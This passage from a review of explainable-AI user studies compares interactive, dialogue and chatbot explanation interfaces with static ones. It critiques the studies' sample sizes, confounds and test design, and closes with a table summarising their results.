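The groups did behave differently. People in the user-control group were about twice as active as those in the fixed group, measured by cases opened and sets of counterfactuals requested. They excluded features a third of the time, compared with 14% for the computer's random settings. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to simplify the task. The randomized group spent the longest on each case, perhaps because they were trying to work out why the settings changed.

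People with user control were significantly more frustrated than those in either of the other groups. They also reported the highest mental demand, although the paper reports a significant difference only from the fixed group. They rated their own understanding lowest, significantly below the fixed group, even though they had learned about as much. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, people with interactive versions felt they understood more.

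The sliders may have caused part of the frustration. According to one part of the paper, lower settings made a feature more likely to change, except for the lowest setting, which prevented any change. The description of the weights in another part implies the opposite. If the first description is right, moving a slider from −4 to −5 would have turned a feature that changed often into one that never changed, which could have confused users.

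### How much 64 people can show

A small study can miss a real difference. Kölmel and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but the averages imply about 21 people in each. A study with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on this test. It would detect a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. For their chatbot experiment, Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people per group to detect a medium effect.

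The user-controlled group scored slightly lower than the fixed group. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.6 points (roughly 0.4 standard deviations). User control could therefore have had a modest benefit in this task, but probably not one as large as the benefit of editing applicants in the admissions experiment.

That comparison is limited because the two studies gave people different kinds of control. Cheng and colleagues let people change a case and see the model's decision. Kölmel and colleagues let them adjust a program that searched for cases, which is less direct and probably harder to learn from. An officer who wants to know how higher savings would affect a decision would much rather type in a higher amount than adjust the weight on savings in a formula.

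The study also had no truly static group, because even the fixed group could explore by moving between cases and requesting counterfactuals repeatedly. The experiment therefore tests whether more control over exploration helps, but shows little about whether exploration itself does.

The groups were also not perfectly matched. The fixed group could never require a feature to stay the same, so it could not see some of the counterfactuals available to the other groups. It also seems to have looked at fewer explanations, with roughly 30 sets of counterfactuals per person compared with more than 70 in each of the other groups. These differences favoured the groups with varied settings, so they cannot explain why those groups failed to do better. The fairest test of control itself compares the randomized and user-controlled groups, which could see the same kinds of counterfactuals, and their scores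 were also close.

The task's simplicity is a more serious problem. The researchers calculated the outcome by adding and subtracting feature values, with some random noise. Anyone who noticed that counterfactuals tended to change A, B and C could name the right features, and thirty minutes was plenty of time to do so. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too simple for control to matter much. Control might help more with a complicated model, where a person has to choose the right comparison from thousands, but it could also be more frustrating.

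(The paper says that participants answered two questions about how to reverse an outcome, but reports averages of more than two correct answers. It probably swapped the labels of two kinds of question, which would not affect the totals.)

### Choosing what to ask

In a dialogue, a user controls which explanation comes next. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of control in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, with 200 non-experts and a model that predicted income. The static group received a report with all the explanations for a case. The interactive group chose from a list of prepared questions and read the answers in a chat window. The explanations included anchors and what would happen if a feature changed.

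Participants first predicted the outcome for ten people without help, to measure how well they could do by intuition. They then worked through ten more cases. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and predicted the outcome for an altered version of the case. Finally, they returned to the first ten people and predicted the model's output for each, without explanations. This is a proper simulation task because participants could not look up the answers.

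The dialogue group did better on this final test (p < 0.004). If the groups were about equal in size and the p-value was close to 0.004, a random person from the dialogue group would have outscored one from the static group roughly six times out of ten, which would be a modest benefit.

Extra information cannot explain the dialogue group's advantage, since the static group received every explanation that the dialogue group could have asked for. In this respect, the experiment is better evidence for interactivity than the admissions experiment. One likely reason for the advantage is that the full report was too long to help, like the complete description of the eight-feature model in the apartment price experiments. A shorter report with well-chosen explanations might have worked as well as the dialogue, but the study did not test one.

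Mindlin and colleagues criticize the admissions experiment for not measuring what people would have guessed before they saw any explanation. The missing baseline makes it hard to tell how much each person learned, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to interfaces at random. People with good intuitions should therefore have been spread fairly evenly across the interfaces.

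Free conversation gives people even more choice. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), Tong Zhang, Jessie Yang and Boyang Li had participants look at fixed explanations and then discuss them with a human expert. After the conversation, participants rated their own comprehension higher and were better at choosing the most accurate of three models from the explanations. But an expert can add information that the explanation lacks and correct mistakes that a user wouldn't think to ask about. Choosing an accurate model is also different from knowing how it behaves, as with the Airbnb models that Dinu and colleagues used.

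### A chatbot that explains what a chart leaves out

In the interviews with nine people about credit cards, a chatbot did not correct some misreadings of charts. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a new version, Explanation Navigator, and in September 2026 reported an online experiment with 316 people.

Participants saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. One third had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. Another third had a chatbot that told them when the chart could not answer a question, and why. The rest had the full Navigator, which did the same and then supplied another explanation that answered the question. For example, if someone looking at ICE curves asked which feature was most important, the Navigator could explain that the curves do not show this and then display a SHAP chart.

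The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The chart contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Explanation | Help | Correct when the chart has the answer | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | None | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| SHAP | Limits only | 79.2% | 49.7% |
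| SHAP | Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| ICE | None | about 76% | 16.4% |
| ICE | Limits only | about 72% | 34.3% |
| ICE | Full Navigator | about 89% | 60.6% |

With the full Navigator, people did about 13 points better on questions answerable from the chart, for both SHAP and ICE explanations. The gains were much larger on questions not answerable from the chart, at 37 points for SHAP and about 44 for ICE. The ICE figures are approximations derived from the overall results.

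Over all ten questions, Xuan and colleagues report an increase from 49.3% to 76.0% for SHAP and from 40.1% to 72.0% for ICE. The SHAP totals do not match the separate results in the table, which imply an increase from about 44% to 72%, but the gain is nearly the same either way.

The results are impressive, especially because participants took the test without the chatbot. But the correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell". Someone who always gave that answer, without looking at the chart, would score 60%, above the average for participants who never had the chatbot.

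If the Navigator's users had rejected every question, they would have done worse on the ones that the chart could answer. But they could still have learned which types of question to reject. The chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not show, along with suggested questions much like those in the test. One suggestion was to ask whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score. Someone who remembered that a SHAP chart cannot answer this could get the test question right without understanding why.

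Both chatbot groups also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for people with only the chart. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attention that the chatbot groups gave to the charts.

Time matters less when comparing the two chatbots, because their users spent similar amounts of time with them and received the same instructions. On questions the chart could not answer, users of the full Navigator scored 16 points higher for SHAP and 26 points higher for ICE than users of the chatbot that gave only the limits. So supplying a second explanation after the correction probably helps.

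No group received the second explanation without the correction. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the second explanation alone had not worked reliably in their interviews, but they interviewed too few people to show how much it would help. The experiment also had no group that received a written page listing the chart's limits and showing the other explanations, so it cannot show whether people benefited from the conversation or from the information in it. The admissions experiment has the same problem.

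The test measured how well people read a chart, which someone can do perfectly while knowing little about the model. One question asked the ICE group whether a higher on-time payment rate would raise other applicants' scores. People who answered "cannot tell" were right not to generalize from one applicant, but they hadn't learned whose scores would rise. This caution is still valuable, because all nine interviewees had wrongly assumed that one applicant's curves applied to everybody. However, the paper reports only combined test scores, so it's unclear how much people improved on this question.

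### Did anyone have to find a condition?

| Study | What users controlled | Same information in each group? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (2019) | An applicant's attributes | No, more with interactivity | 12 questions about the model | About 1.6 more correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | A case's details | No, more with interactivity | Accuracy of decisions | No clear gain, but higher perceived usefulness for reoffending |
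| Bove and colleagues (2022) | Order of cards, extra pages | No, more with exploration | 22 statements about one price | No gain, but higher satisfaction |
| Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) | Questions to an expert | No, more after the conversation | Choosing the most accurate model | Improvement |
| Mindlin and colleagues (2024) | Which explanations to read | Static group received everything | Predicting the model's output | Dialogue group did better |
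| Kölmel and colleagues (2026) | Settings for counterfactuals | Nearly | 10-point test on the model | No significant difference, more frustration |
| Xuan and colleagues (2026) | Questions to a chatbot | No, more with a chatbot | Reading a chart and its limits | Large improvement |

None of these studies tested whether people who explore a model freely can discover when a feature matters. In two of them, whether a feature mattered did not depend on any condition, because the admissions model was linear and the data in the counterfactual experiment came from simple addition and subtraction.

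The insurance model contained feature interactions because it multiplied the expected cost of a claim by the expected number of claims. A car that raises the expected cost from €500 to €600 therefore adds €20 to the price for a driver with 0.2 expected claims a year, and €40 for a driver with 0.4. One type of quiz statement was that a feature would probably affect someone else's price differently. Participants could get this right by knowing that effects vary between customers, without knowing which customers pay more or why.

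The Navigator could have helped people find conditions that change how much a feature matters. Its software could recalculate a score after a change and measure feature importance within a group of applicants, so a participant could have checked whether the number of loans mattered more for people who often paid late. But no test question covered such a pattern. The income study's prediction task could have shown whether people had learned a condition, but only if the researchers had scored cases that met the condition separately from cases that didn't.

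This gap makes it risky to apply the admissions experiment's positive result to a model like the lender's. The admissions model was linear, so someone who edited a single applicant and assumed the effect was the same for everyone would have done well on the quiz. The same assumption would mislead an officer about the lender's model.
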